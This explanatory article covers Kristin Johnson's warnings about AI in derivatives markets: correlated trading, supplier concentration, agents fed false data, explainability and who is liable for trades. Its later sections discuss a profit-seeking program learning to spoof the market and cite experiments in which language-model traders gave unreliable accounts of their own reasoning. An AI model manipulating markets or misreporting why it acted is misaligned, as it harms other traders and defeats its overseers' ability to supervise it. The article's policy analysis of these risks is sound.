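# Kristin N. Johnson on AI risks in derivatives and financial markets

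## Who is Kristin Johnson, and what has she said about AI in financial markets?

Kristin N. Johnson is an American law professor who served from March 2022 to September 2025 as a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal regulator of derivatives markets. In speeches and statements from 2023 onward, she argued that AI could make those markets cheaper to use and easier to police. She also warned that it could help fraudsters, make many firms dependent on the same few suppliers, and make manipulation harder to prove. In November 2026, President Donald Trump nominated her to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock and bond markets.

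### Derivatives and their regulator

A derivative is a contract, such as a future, option or swap, whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose a farmer expects to harvest 5,000 bushels of wheat and in spring sells a future at $6 a bushel. If wheat has fallen to $5 by harvest, the farmer earns $5,000 less on the grain but gains $5,000 on the future. The buyer may be a miller who fears a price rise, or a trading firm betting on one. Because they all trade on what they expect, the futures price is also a public estimate of what wheat will be worth. In *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson On Her Departure* (2025), Johnson named price discovery, hedging and risk management as the functions of these markets, and agriculture, energy and finance as the sectors that rely on them most.

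Most customers reach a futures exchange through a broker, legally called a futures commission merchant. Once two orders match, a clearinghouse steps between buyer and seller and collects collateral, or margin, from both, so that one side's default does not fall on the other. When prices move, the losing side has to pay in more, often the same day. This protects the winners, but after a sharp move it also leaves many traders looking for cash at once. Brokers must keep customers' margin separate from their own money. Johnson discussed this rule in her *Farewell Address Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in September 2025.

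Congress created the CFTC in 1974. The agency registers exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers and swap dealers, writes rules for them, and brings civil cases for fraud and manipulation. It is small, with a little over 700 staff according to one speech on its website. Its oversight of swaps is fairly new, because Congress exempted much of that market from the agency's governing statute as the market grew, and changed this only with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The agency has very detailed data on futures, and Johnson described three streams of it in *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of Finance* (2023), her Manuel F. Cohen Lecture at George Washington University. Staff use end-of-day positions to look for large concentrations. They search records of every executed trade, timestamped to the nanosecond, for manipulation. They also search the messages behind each order for spoofing, which means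 placing orders one intends to cancel, usually to move the price.

The CFTC has five seats by law, and no party may hold more than three. Rules and enforcement cases need a majority vote. The chair sets the agenda and directs the staff, and Johnson was never chair. An individual commissioner can vote, publish statements, give speeches and sponsor an advisory committee. Johnson sponsored the Market Risk Advisory Committee (MRAC), whose members come from exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers, academia and public interest groups. Its recommendations do not bind the Commission. So when Johnson "called for" something, she was asking her fellow commissioners to act.

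Johnson's work can be hard to separate from the agency's. On 25 January 2024, CFTC staff published a Request for Comment, a set of public questions on the use of AI in the markets the agency regulates. In *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Statement on the CFTC RFC on AI* (2024), issued that day, Johnson credited four staff divisions and the general counsel's office with the drafting and thanked them for incorporating comments from her office. By May 2025, she was recalling that she had rolled up her sleeves "during a winter storm" and worked with senior staff to develop it. The two accounts are compatible, though the second gives her a larger role.

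### The road from fast trading to AI

Johnson worked at Goldman Sachs before law school. She later clerked for a federal judge, practised at the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett in New York and London, and became an in-house lawyer at JPMorgan Chase. She then taught law at Tulane and at Emory, where she held a named chair. President Joe Biden nominated her to the CFTC in autumn 2021. The Senate confirmed her unanimously on 28 March 2022, and she took office two days later.

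Johnson came to AI through her research on high-speed trading. In 2017 she published *Regulating Innovation*, an article on high-frequency trading in dark pools, which are private venues that do not display orders to the public. In a passage she later read in the Cohen Lecture, she argued that financial statutes had enforced disclosure, transparency and fairness for almost a century, and that computer-driven trading put all three under strain. Her examples were co-location (renting space for one's computers beside the exchange's), front-running (trading ahead of an order one knows is coming) and spoofing. None of these practices requires machine learning, but she cites the article as part of her research on AI in finance, which she dates back to 2008. This helps explain why her warnings about AI so often return to older episodes of automated trading.

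The second strand of her work was bias. In 2019 she published an article in the *Fordham Law Review* with Frank Pasquale and Jennifer Chapman on machine learning and bias in finance. She testified to the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI that July, and to one of the committee's subcommittees in April 2021. In *Futureproofing Financial Markets* (2024), she recalled telling Congress in 2019 that models trained on incomplete or inaccurate data may give biased results. A lender's model that learns from past decisions, for example, can repeat any unfairness in them on every application it scores. She has also raised privacy concerns, objecting to firms using people's data for purposes those people do not know about, especially data on health, religion or sexual orientation. She wants firms to store data securely and test their tools periodically.

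Most of her examples here come from consumer credit and facial recognition, which the CFTC does not regulate. That may be why she said less about bias in later speeches. In January 2025 she briefly mentioned bias and privacy as risks she had raised before, and at Brookings that September she did not mention bias.

### What she counts as AI

Johnson's working definition of AI comes from a 2021 essay she wrote with Carla Reyes, another law professor. They borrowed a phrase from the legal scholar Ryan Calo, describing AI as "a set of techniques aimed at approximating some aspect of human or animal cognition". They wrote that an agreed definition beyond this "remains elusive" because the term covers a large collection of sciences rather than a single invention. They also quoted the scholar Harry Surden, who lists statistics, linguistics, neuroscience and philosophy among the fields that contribute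 to AI.

In the Cohen Lecture, Johnson then described the main ways machines learn. In supervised learning, the developer gives the algorithm inputs and the right answers, and it works out rules that connect them. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for structure in the data without being given answers. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts in response to feedback on its performance. She cautioned that "learning" in this sense involves no grasp of abstract concepts, and concluded that such methods do badly on questions of equity, justice and ethics. That conclusion looks weaker now than it did in 2023, given how well language models have since handled abstract argument.

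Later in the same lecture, however, Johnson said that for simplicity she would call all of these technologies "generative AI". Most people use that term only for models that produce new text, images or code, but she also applied it to predictive tools. Readers who assume the narrower meaning will think of chatbots when she often meant pricing models or credit scores. The definition of AI also matters for regulation, because futures traders have used algorithms for decades and regulators writing a rule for "AI" have to specify which of them it covers. The Request for Comment put this question to the industry, and Johnson called the question critical.

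For the uses of AI in derivatives markets she relies on a list that the CFTC's innovation office drew up in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It has ten headings, which Johnson read to the futures industry in April 2024:

- trading, which takes in market intelligence, automated advice, gauging sentiment from text, algorithmic trading and choosing where to send an order
- risk management, such as setting margin, monitoring trades and detecting fraud
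- risk assessment and hedging
- saving resources such as energy and computing power
- "RegTech", meaning tools for surveillance and reporting
- compliance, for instance checking customers' identities and screening for money laundering
- record-keeping, including trade histories built from voice or text
- data processing and analytics
- cybersecurity
- customer service

She repeated the list almost word for word in *Charting the Future of Financial Regulation*, a January 2025 keynote at the University of Chicago, and added a Treasury finding that financial firms were by then experimenting with generative tools. The list is a good inventory of where firms use models, but it does not show how many firms use them or how much they depend on them. Johnson knew this, and much of what she asked for in 2024 was a way to collect that information.

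Johnson acknowledges that AI has many benefits. In 2023 she said it could improve pricing models, speed up clearing and settlement, shorten document review and bring cheaper financial services to people who now depend on payday loans and check-cashing shops. At a meeting of an MRAC subcommittee on 15 March 2024, she praised its efficiency in trade execution, price prediction and risk management (Eyber, 2024, *CFTC Commissioner Johnson highlights potential and risks of AI*). At Brookings she said she could identify at least a dozen valuable uses, and that surveillance and compliance came to mind first. She thinks regulators benefit too, and said the CFTC first used AI in enforcement in a 2020 project to find foreign firms that should have registered but had not.

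### From alarm to proposals

The Cohen Lecture, which the CFTC dates to 12 October 2023 (Johnson's later footnotes give the 17th), was mostly a warning. Johnson told the story of a branch manager in Hong Kong who transferred $35 million after a call in the cloned voice of a company director. She used the 2010 "flash crash" to show how hard it can be to determine what part a trading algorithm played in a market collapse. She called in broad terms for accountability, transparency, and "sufficiently rigorous evaluation" of AI at large institutions and in services to vulnerable consumers. Under the heading "A Call to Action" she mostly described what the White House, the Senate and the European Union were doing. She did not ask the CFTC for any particular rule on AI.

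In *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets* (2024), a speech to the New York City Bar Association on 23 February, Johnson promised three policy interventions. On 25 April, she told the Futures Industry Association, the trade body for brokers and exchanges, about three that she had pressed in a series of speeches: heavier penalties for using AI in fraud or manipulation, a principles-based framework for AI, and a task force drawn from several regulators. She had made much the same case at New York University on 10 April, according to Eyber's *CFTC Commissioner Johnson advocates for responsible AI integration in financial markets* (2024).

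The April speeches also covered practical steps. MRAC had just adopted a plan to look into a survey of registrants' use of AI and into possible new guidance or rules. Johnson herself proposed the modest step of adding questions about AI to the questionnaire the CFTC already sends out for its annual systems examinations. In early May she took her agenda to the agency's Technology Advisory Committee. She then extended it to decentralised finance, where software on a blockchain replaces the broker or exchange, in a speech that The Block covered in *CFTC Commissioner Johnson proposes AI recommendations, looping in DeFi* (2024).

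In 2025 Johnson's emphasis shifted again, and she put cyber risk and suppliers at the front of her case about AI. In a speech in Chicago on 24 January, four days after a new administration took office, she said the risks regulators now had to track were cybersecurity, reliance on third parties, concentration among suppliers, and a shortage of skilled people. She also asked for an AI fraud task force inside the CFTC's enforcement division. She had addressed cyber risk and suppliers before. MRAC had held a hearing in March 2023 on the cyberattack on ION, a company that runs back-office software for derivatives firms, and her statement on the Request for Comment had a section on each subject. In another 2025 speech, quoted in *CFTC Commissioner Urges Global Regulators to Cooperate on AI and Cybersecurity*, she explained that as AI moves into core infrastructure, cyber resilience becomes "a systemic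 concern, not just an operational one".

Johnson discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, only briefly and only in her later speeches. In her departure statement of 21 May 2025, she included "generative and agentic AI" among technologies whose power and limits regulators were still learning to understand. In another speech, published by Mondo Visione, she illustrated the limits of generative AI with a model that gave highly accurate driving directions in New York City until researchers added street closures and detours, when its accuracy dropped sharply. Similarly, a model used in markets may perform well for years while conditions resemble its training data, then fail when they change. But her example involved an earlier model and is of little use for judging the agents of late 2026.

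Johnson's proposals had changed by her Brookings farewell on 3 September 2025, when she asked regulators to harmonise their expectations, share more information, strengthen crisis recovery, and tackle concentration and weak points in supply chains. She still warned that criminals would use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, but she no longer proposed heavier penalties. Her proposals were now closer to a programme for operational resilience than to an AI law, and most would apply equally to a cloud provider that ran no AI.

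### After the CFTC

Johnson's term had expired in spring 2025, and she gave the Brookings speech at the end of her time at the agency. She joined the law faculty at George Washington University, and GW Law's profile, *Kristin Johnson*, also lists a visiting professorship at the London School of Economics and a research fellowship at Cambridge. When she announced her departure, she had two co-authored books on AI and the law forthcoming, a Cambridge University Press handbook and a casebook.

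On 12 November 2026, Trump nominated her to the SEC for a term ending on 5 June 2029. She would fill the seat that Caroline Crenshaw, the commission's last Democrat, had left in January. The SEC also has five seats, of which one party can hold at most three. Almazora (2026) reported in *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC's empty commission seats* that only two were filled, both by Republicans. The CFTC had only its chairman. Trump nominated two people to join him, including Matthew Rowland, who had worked on Johnson's staff.

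At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 19 November, senators asked Johnson and her fellow nominee, the Republican Steven Levine, about AI, prediction markets and tokenisation. CFi.CN's *特朗普任内首现两党SEC提名 银行监管重点浮现* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, described Johnson as a relatively moderate choice who had worked well with Republicans at the CFTC. The committee approved both nominees by 24 votes to 0 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026). As of early December, the full Senate had not yet voted. If it does not vote before the new Congress convenes in January, the nominations would generally go back to the White House.

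## How could AI make derivatives markets less stable?

Johnson's speeches describe two ways AI could spread trouble through a derivatives market. Firms with similar models or data may all try to sell at once, and firms that depend on the same few suppliers may all lose a vital service at once. She separately asks whether the cost of technology could leave a market dominated by a few traders.

### Firms that trade alike

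In February 2024, Johnson told the New York City Bar Association that she wanted regulators to take an inventory of AI across financial markets and assess "the correlations that may exist" and could create systemic risk. In a list of principles for trading technology, she then asked about risks from "technology used unilaterally or in combination with firms using similar technologies". She did not estimate how similar different firms' models are.

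Economists usually call it herding when many traders make the same trade at the same time, whether by imitation or because they use similar models or data. Johnson does not use the word in her 2025 speeches at Yale, Dallas and London. Other regulators have used it, including her fellow commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero and Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. In a May 2023 speech, *Lessons From Mrs. O'Leary's Cow*, Gensler said that under stress "otherwise uncorrelated actors can suddenly become correlated" and warned that AI could increase herding.

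This example, which is not Johnson's, illustrates the scale. Suppose twenty firms trade the same future, and each firm's net order in a given minute averages zero with a standard deviation of 100 contracts. Let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' orders, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total is the sum of the firms' own variances (10,000 each) and 380 covariances (10,000 × ρ each), so the standard deviation of total orders is 100 × √(20 × (1 + 19ρ)). Suppose orders follow a bell curve and the rest of the market can comfortably absorb 1,000 contracts in either direction.

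| Correlation between firms (ρ) | Standard deviation of total orders | Chance that the total exceeds 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 762 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1,449 | 49% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 62% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of an overload from one in forty to almost one in five. Each firm's orders vary as much in the last row as in the first, so a risk manager who looked at only one firm would see no difference. Only someone who could see the whole market could detect the problem, which is a good argument for Johnson's inventory.

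Correlated trading can also be healthy. If drought ruins the wheat crop, every firm should want to buy wheat futures, and the price should rise. It becomes dangerous when firms share a mistake or have to sell more than others are ready to buy.

That first wave of orders can trigger margin calls that cause a second. After a price fall, traders who cannot find the cash for a margin call have to sell, which pushes the price down further. Johnson (2024), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Before the Market Risk Advisory Committee*, quoted a committee report on how this could happen in the Treasury basis trade, which need not involve AI. Usually, a fund buys government bonds with borrowed money and sells futures on them, expecting a small gap between the two prices to close. If the futures rise, the fund owes margin. Its bonds normally rise too, but under stress the two prices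 can diverge, and the report warned that for highly leveraged investors small changes of this kind could lead to large margin calls or forced sales. The fund's lenders, who often lend only overnight, may also decline to renew their loans. Either problem can force the fund to sell even if it is right about where prices will end up.

The firms that normally stand ready to buy tend to buy less when prices jump, because they might be unable to resell the contracts. If the market's capacity in the illustration halves to 500 contracts, the chance of exceeding it at a correlation of 0.5 rises from 49% to 73%.

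### What the Flash Crash can show

Johnson's usual historical example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices and the futures on them fell 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded. In her Cohen Lecture (2023), she said investigators at first traced the crash to one institutional investor, whose algorithm rapidly sold 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Speaking in New York, she drew on the joint report by CFTC and SEC staff, which found that automated execution of a large order "can trigger extreme price movements". The report also found that interactions between execution programs and trading algorithms can quickly drain a market of liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much.

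The selling program was very simple. According to the joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, it aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were willing to hold what it sold. The E-mini stopped falling when the exchange's systems automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

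At those values, each contract was worth about $54,700, so a 5% fall cost a trader holding 1,000 contracts about $2.7 million. The rebound soon reversed most of these losses. If prices had stayed down until the evening, the losses would have led to margin calls.

The episode shows that a market can break down without any machine learning, through one crude rule and other programs' reactions to it. US authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of manipulating the same contract, so the 2010 account of the cause is incomplete. The episode supports safeguards on all automated trading, such as pauses and limits on order size. It is weaker support for Johnson's worry about "similar technologies", because the seller and the high-speed traders ran different programs for different purposes.

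The 2010 crash also can't show how a learning model would behave, because that would depend on the model's training and limits. A model trained to sell at the best price might well detect that its own orders were driving the price down and slow its selling, which the 2010 program could not do. But a model trained only on years when buyers always came back might keep selling when they did not.

### Would AI traders follow the crowd?

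AI could plausibly make herding less common. People panic, and they copy one another because they assume that others know something they don't. A model might do less of both.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models herd. They put the models in the place of human subjects in classic laboratory studies, where players take turns trading an asset whose value they do not know. Each player gets a private hint about the value and can see what earlier players did. A player who ignores a good hint to follow the others is herding. The models relied mainly on their private hints and made more rational choices than people had. But they showed some human-like biases, and when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, they could be led to herd when following the others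 was the profitable choice.

This is good evidence against one form of herding, in which traders copy each other. It is much weaker evidence about the form Johnson asked about. In the game, the hints are private. In a real market, many firms may put the same data through the same model and so get the same hint. If the model follows that hint, the firms will trade alike even though none of them is copying another. Replacing people with models could therefore reduce imitation and still raise the correlation in the illustration above.

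There is less evidence from actual trading. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund looked at exchange-traded funds that use AI to pick investments. These funds traded far more often than other actively managed funds, and several traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020. The IMF took this as a sign that such funds might sell together under stress. But higher turnover is only indirect evidence, since funds can trade more without trading in the same direction, and these funds hold mostly shares rather than futures.

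AI could also make strategies more varied. Cheaper tools let small firms analyse data that only large ones could afford to study before, and two firms with opposite aims may use the same model. A farmer and a miller, for example, could take opposite sides of a wheat future on the same model's advice. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that firms sharing a model will make the same trades. It is less reassuring in a crisis, when firms with different aims may all need cash at the same time.

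The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, shared Johnson's concern in April 2025. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, it warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress. The concern is plausible, but whether AI makes derivatives markets less stable depends heavily on how closely the orders of AI-using firms in futures markets move together, and neither the laboratory games nor the fund data measure this.

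### Many firms, few suppliers

There is stronger reason to worry about suppliers, because failures at shared suppliers have already disrupted many firms at once. Johnson (2025) gave her fullest account of this risk in *Keynote Remarks of Commissioner Johnson for Governing Data at IIB&L Center*, delivered at Yale Law School in April 2025. She explained that AI is expensive to develop, so many firms license it or outsource the work, and smaller firms often have no alternative. The models also need a lot of computing power, which firms rent from cloud providers. Some of the largest exchanges have made long-term commitments to these providers. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, signed a ten-year partnership with Google Cloud in 2021.

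Three days later, Johnson (2025), in *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at GAIM Ops AI Summit*, gave one reason why there are so few suppliers to choose from. Few companies can provide a cloud service that is available worldwide and secure enough for financial firms to meet their legal duties on data. Strict security standards make each supplier safer, but they also reduce the number of suppliers, so more firms suffer if one fails.

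Johnson cited an S&P Global estimate that ten providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, have almost 90% of the market. She also cited a Synergy Research Group figure of 73% for the combined share of the top three cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The cloud figure is more worrying, because ten suppliers still offer a fair choice. But both figures describe the economy in general, and a derivatives broker might use quite different suppliers.

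*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, covered 118 financial firms. They reported that a third of their uses of AI came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers the firms named and 44% of the model providers, so the supply of models was less concentrated than that of cloud services, at least in the UK in 2024. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main AI-related weaknesses. In October 2025 it added that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these weaknesses.

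The attack on ION shows how such a failure spreads through derivatives markets. Johnson recounted at Yale that when ransomware disabled the company's software in January 2023, the many brokers that relied on it had to match and settle trades by hand. They struggled to calculate the margin due, and the CFTC could not publish its regular reports on traders' positions on time. The brokers had made no bad trades, and even a firm with excellent security was exposed because it relied on ION.

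Her second case involved a longer chain of suppliers, which exposed Bybit, a crypto exchange, to risks from its suppliers' suppliers as well as its own. In February 2025 hackers got into the computer of a developer at a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They obtained credentials for the company's Amazon cloud storage and used them to insert malicious code into the software. The code altered what Bybit saw on its screens, and a scheduled transfer of more than $1.4 billion went to the thieves.

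Both cases are evidence about shared software, not AI, as is the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals around the world. Extending that evidence to AI models seems reasonable to me, and AI may even make the problem worse. Staff can match trades by hand for a few days, as they did after the ION attack, but they could hardly replace a model that processes thousands of prices a second.

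A model can also make errors while it is still online. If a supplier released a flawed update, every firm that used the model might misjudge the same risk at the same time. Their previously unrelated orders could then move together, producing the correlated trading described in the first mechanism, with no warning in past data.

In *Regulators Roundtable On Financial Markets Innovation And Supervision Of Emergent Technology*, her remarks to fellow regulators in London on 14 July 2025, Johnson (2025) asked what happens when institutions come to rely on a handful of AI models or platforms and "those systems fail or are compromised." She proposed that regulators supervise critical suppliers together, through shared resilience tests, pooled audits and open reporting of incidents.

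Johnson (2025) reports in *Recap Of 2025 Regulators Roundtable On Financial Markets Innovation* that officials from the United States, Britain and Europe agreed that growing reliance on cloud, cybersecurity and AI providers may create new risks. Only some of them raised the possibility that a provider's failure could threaten the system as a whole. The summary does not identify which regulators raised this concern because the meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which bars attributing remarks to participants.

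### When the software acts by itself

Johnson discussed AI agents in her May 2025 keynote remarks at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and was fairly optimistic about them. She expected an agent to cope with the street closures that the model in her New York driving example had failed to handle. She also thought agents could track threats to a market in real time and recommend how to reduce them.

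Johnson's main concern was the data that AI agents read. Someone could use generative AI to produce false data and place it where agents would find it. A badly designed agent might act on that data, take in the results and act again, in what she called a "continuous loop of improper data and feedback". She also listed hijacking, the absence of a human in the loop and "concentration risk among a limited number of providers" as risks.

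She did not apply the loop to trading, but one easily could. An agent might read an invented report of a failed harvest and buy wheat futures, raising the price. Other agents might take the rise as confirmation of the report and buy as well. Their purchases would then seem to confirm the report to the first agent. Human traders have fallen for rumours in similar ways for centuries. Agents could do so faster, and possibly in larger numbers, but they could also check a rumour against satellite images or weather records faster than most people could read it. Johnson offered no example of an agent that had disturbed a market, so this part of her case was a forecast.

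### Could a few traders dominate?

In February 2024, Johnson raised a separate question about trading firms rather than their suppliers, asking whether the cost of critical technology, or access to it, meant that "one or a small number of participants dominate markets". A month earlier, Johnson had welcomed a question about harm to competition in the CFTC staff's Request for Comment.

Johnson did not explain how dominance would make a market less stable, but the most likely route is through liquidity. If three firms with the best models do most of the buying and selling, the market may work very well on ordinary days, with low costs for everyone. But if one of them withdraws during a shock, the market loses a large part of its capacity. The remaining firms may also be able to charge more for trading when customers most need it.

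At Yale, Johnson cited an MRAC study that found the number of brokers holding customers' funds fell by 58% from 2003 to 2023, while the funds they held grew by more than 700%. The study pointed to operating costs and capital requirements as reasons for the decline, and most of the period came before firms could buy generative AI. The figures show that a derivatives business can become concentrated, but not that AI is the cause.

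Reducing either kind of concentration may also increase the other. Small firms can compete better with the biggest traders if they can rent good models from a large supplier, so outside suppliers may keep the market competitive. But as more small firms do this, more of them depend on the same supplier. A regulator who discouraged this dependence could end up protecting the few firms that can afford to build their own models.

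## Who answers for a trade made by a model nobody can explain?

A firm that rents its trading model is still responsible for the trades, even if only the supplier knows how the model works. In her February 2024 speech in New York, Johnson therefore made intelligibility her first principle for trading technology. She said a firm's staff should be able to "understand, enunciate, and replicate" the technology's trading outcomes, which requires them to identify the model's inputs and understand how its outputs arise.

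### Explaining a model and testing it

Suppose a model sells 200 wheat futures based on inputs such as recent prices, weather forecasts and news reports. Understanding the output means knowing which of these inputs led to the sale, while replicating it means getting the same sale from the same inputs.

Even reproducing a generative model's decisions can be hard. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran identical copies of simulated markets in which language models traded or set prices. The copies gave the same answers in 94–98% of cases when the researchers ran the models themselves, but in only 23–45% when they called OpenAI's models over the internet. A firm that rents a model may therefore be unable to reproduce a trade even if it saved every input. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, because most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started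 one.

Johnson asked whether managers had a good enough functional understanding of AI to supervise its use. A head of trading may be unable to follow a neural network's calculations, but should know what the program is designed to maximise, which orders it may place and how to stop it. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, Johnson (2024) quoted a suggestion by international securities regulators that firms make designated senior managers responsible for overseeing AI, from development to monitoring.

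Johnson's February speech also covered people outside the firm. Exchanges police their own members, and some exchanges may use AI to set margin or decide whom to discipline. She wanted affected members to be notified and to understand the reasons. For instance, a broker that suddenly owes $20 million more in margin needs to know whether its own positions have become riskier or the model now predicts more volatile prices. Otherwise it can't sensibly dispute the demand or reduce it, and a general description of the model would not help much.

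Explaining a model is different from testing it, and Johnson listed them separately in April 2024. A clearinghouse can test a margin model by counting the days on which losses exceeded the margin, without knowing how the model works. The program that sold E-mini futures in the Flash Crash followed one simple rule that engineers could fully explain, but that did not make it safe. Testing is probably more useful for preventing harm, although it only covers the conditions that testers think to try. Explanation matters more after harm occurs, when someone has to decide who was at fault.

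In *Artificial Intelligence In Financial Markets*, her July 2025 remarks at George Washington University, Johnson said firms were "rightly reticent" to use generative AI where they needed high reliability or explainability. That leaves them free to use it for many other tasks.

### When a person means to cheat

In many of Johnson's examples of AI-enabled fraud, it is easy to tell who had guilty intent. The manager in Hong Kong sent $35 million after hearing a director's cloned voice and receiving emails that seemed to confirm the deal. Johnson, citing a 2021 *Forbes* report, said the emails were also fake. The thieves used AI to make their lie more convincing, and although investigators still have to find them, a court would have little trouble establishing that they meant to steal. The case did not involve derivatives, but fraudsters could use similar methods against a broker or its customers.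 In *Using AI To Combat Cybersecurity and Fraud Risks*, Johnson (2025) warned that AI can mimic the voice, video and behaviour that financial firms use to check a customer's identity.

Some fraudsters only pretend to use AI. Johnson's main example was a South African company that told investors its AI trading bot earned high returns on Bitcoin. The bot did not exist, and the company misappropriated the investors' money. She said the CFTC had used existing law to obtain a $1.7 billion penalty, its largest ever.

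Fake news can also move a whole market. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* says an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused $500 billion in stock market losses within minutes. Someone who sold stock-index futures before posting such an image could profit from the fall. Prosecutors would need to connect the post to the trades, but they would be looking for an ordinary human motive.

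Navinder Sarao is Johnson's best example from the futures market. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes his main spoofing program, which placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the best selling price when he clicked a button. The program moved the orders whenever the market moved, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy supply and sold, which let Sarao buy at a lower price. Only 90 of the 19,888 such orders resulted in even a partial sale.

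His messages to programmers proved what he intended, which the cancellations alone might not have done, because honest traders cancel orders too. In January 2009 he told one programmer that they had to make a prototype workable "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". The next month he asked for an easy way to vary the size of his orders, because otherwise people would notice and make "my spoofing pointless".

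In her Cohen Lecture, Johnson said Sarao had made $50 million in profits before and after the Flash Crash. The court order puts his profits from spoofing at no less than $12.9 million, made up of $9.7 million from the program described above, $1.3 million from a second program and $1.9 million from large orders he placed by hand. He had to give up that sum and pay a penalty of twice as much, a total of more than $38 million according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). Johnson's figure may include profits from his other trading, but she gave it straight after describing the spoofing, so listeners could easily have thought it all came from spoofing.

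Sarao's part in the crash is disputed, though he is guilty of spoofing whether or not he helped cause it. The 2010 official report did not mention him. In the 2016 order, he and the CFTC agreed that he had "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance" that day. For about two hours, his program's orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders in the E-mini order book. But he settled without a trial, so no court tested this account against other explanations. He also switched the program off about five minutes before the market hit bottom, though he kept placing other spoof orders for most of those five minutes. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

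### When a program learns to cheat

In a February 2024 speech, Johnson said that a program that learns from experience might link spoofing with higher returns, and asked what would stop it from adopting the strategy. She had the same worry about other abuses, such as "banging the close", which means trading heavily at the end of the day to move the closing price.

Suppose a firm tells a program only to maximise profit. After some months the program starts placing large sell orders, buying at the lower price that follows and then cancelling the sell orders. Nobody at the firm asked for this. Whether the firm is liable depends on which part of the law the CFTC uses.

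Under the older manipulation test, the CFTC has to prove that the defendant could influence prices, that an artificial price existed, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant specifically intended to cause it. Trading records might well establish all of these except intent. If no person at the firm wanted an artificial price, the firm would probably win. The test is still in use, although Johnson described it as the one the CFTC used before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The court applied these four elements to Sarao's trading up to 2015.

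Rule 180.1, which the CFTC wrote after Dodd-Frank, prohibits manipulative and deceptive schemes, whether intentional or reckless. By the CFTC's definition, people are reckless when they fall so far short of normal caution that they could hardly have failed to realise what they were doing. The CFTC can rely on circumstantial evidence. A firm could therefore be liable if it left the program running while its compliance staff kept reporting the cancelled orders. A firm that had tested the program carefully and was taken by surprise probably would not be liable. A careless firm might also avoid liability, because recklessness requires much more than carelessness.

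To prove spoofing, the CFTC must show that someone intended to cancel the orders, though not that they affected prices. Under its 2013 guidance, recklessness is not enough. Sarao's program had instructions to keep its orders from being filled, but a learning program may develop a tendency to cancel orders in training without any such instruction. The firm would then probably escape liability under the spoofing ban unless someone understood the pattern and let it continue, from which a court might infer intent.

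Johnson has called both the spoofing ban and Rule 180.1 technology-neutral. They apply no matter what tool a trader uses, but the CFTC still has to prove a person's state of mind.

The duty to supervise is much easier to apply. CFTC Rule 166.3 requires registrants to supervise diligently how their staff and agents handle accounts and conduct the firm's business. The CFTC can prove a violation without showing that anyone intended the misconduct or knew about it. A registered broker that let the program trade without checking its cancellations could be liable for poor supervision, even if nobody was liable for spoofing. But the duty doesn't cover unregistered traders. Sarao never registered, and firms that trade only their own money often don't have to.

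### Is the law about to fail?

Johnson quoted Michael Barr (a law professor who later became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision), the computer scientist Michael Wellman and their co-authors. They argue that manipulation law depends on intent, but an algorithm that develops by itself may have no "mental state attributable directly to a designer". Their collaborator Rauterberg (2025) adds in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that a manipulative act, the law's other main requirement, can also be hard to prove. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) reports a similar warning about AI agents from Joe Hall, a partner at the firm.

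The argument for holding a person responsible is that someone still chose the program's goal, let it trade and could have watched what it did. Rule 180.1 applies if that person was reckless, and Rule 166.3 applies if a registrant supervised badly. Published experiments strengthen this argument because firms can no longer plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen a program learning to manipulate the market.

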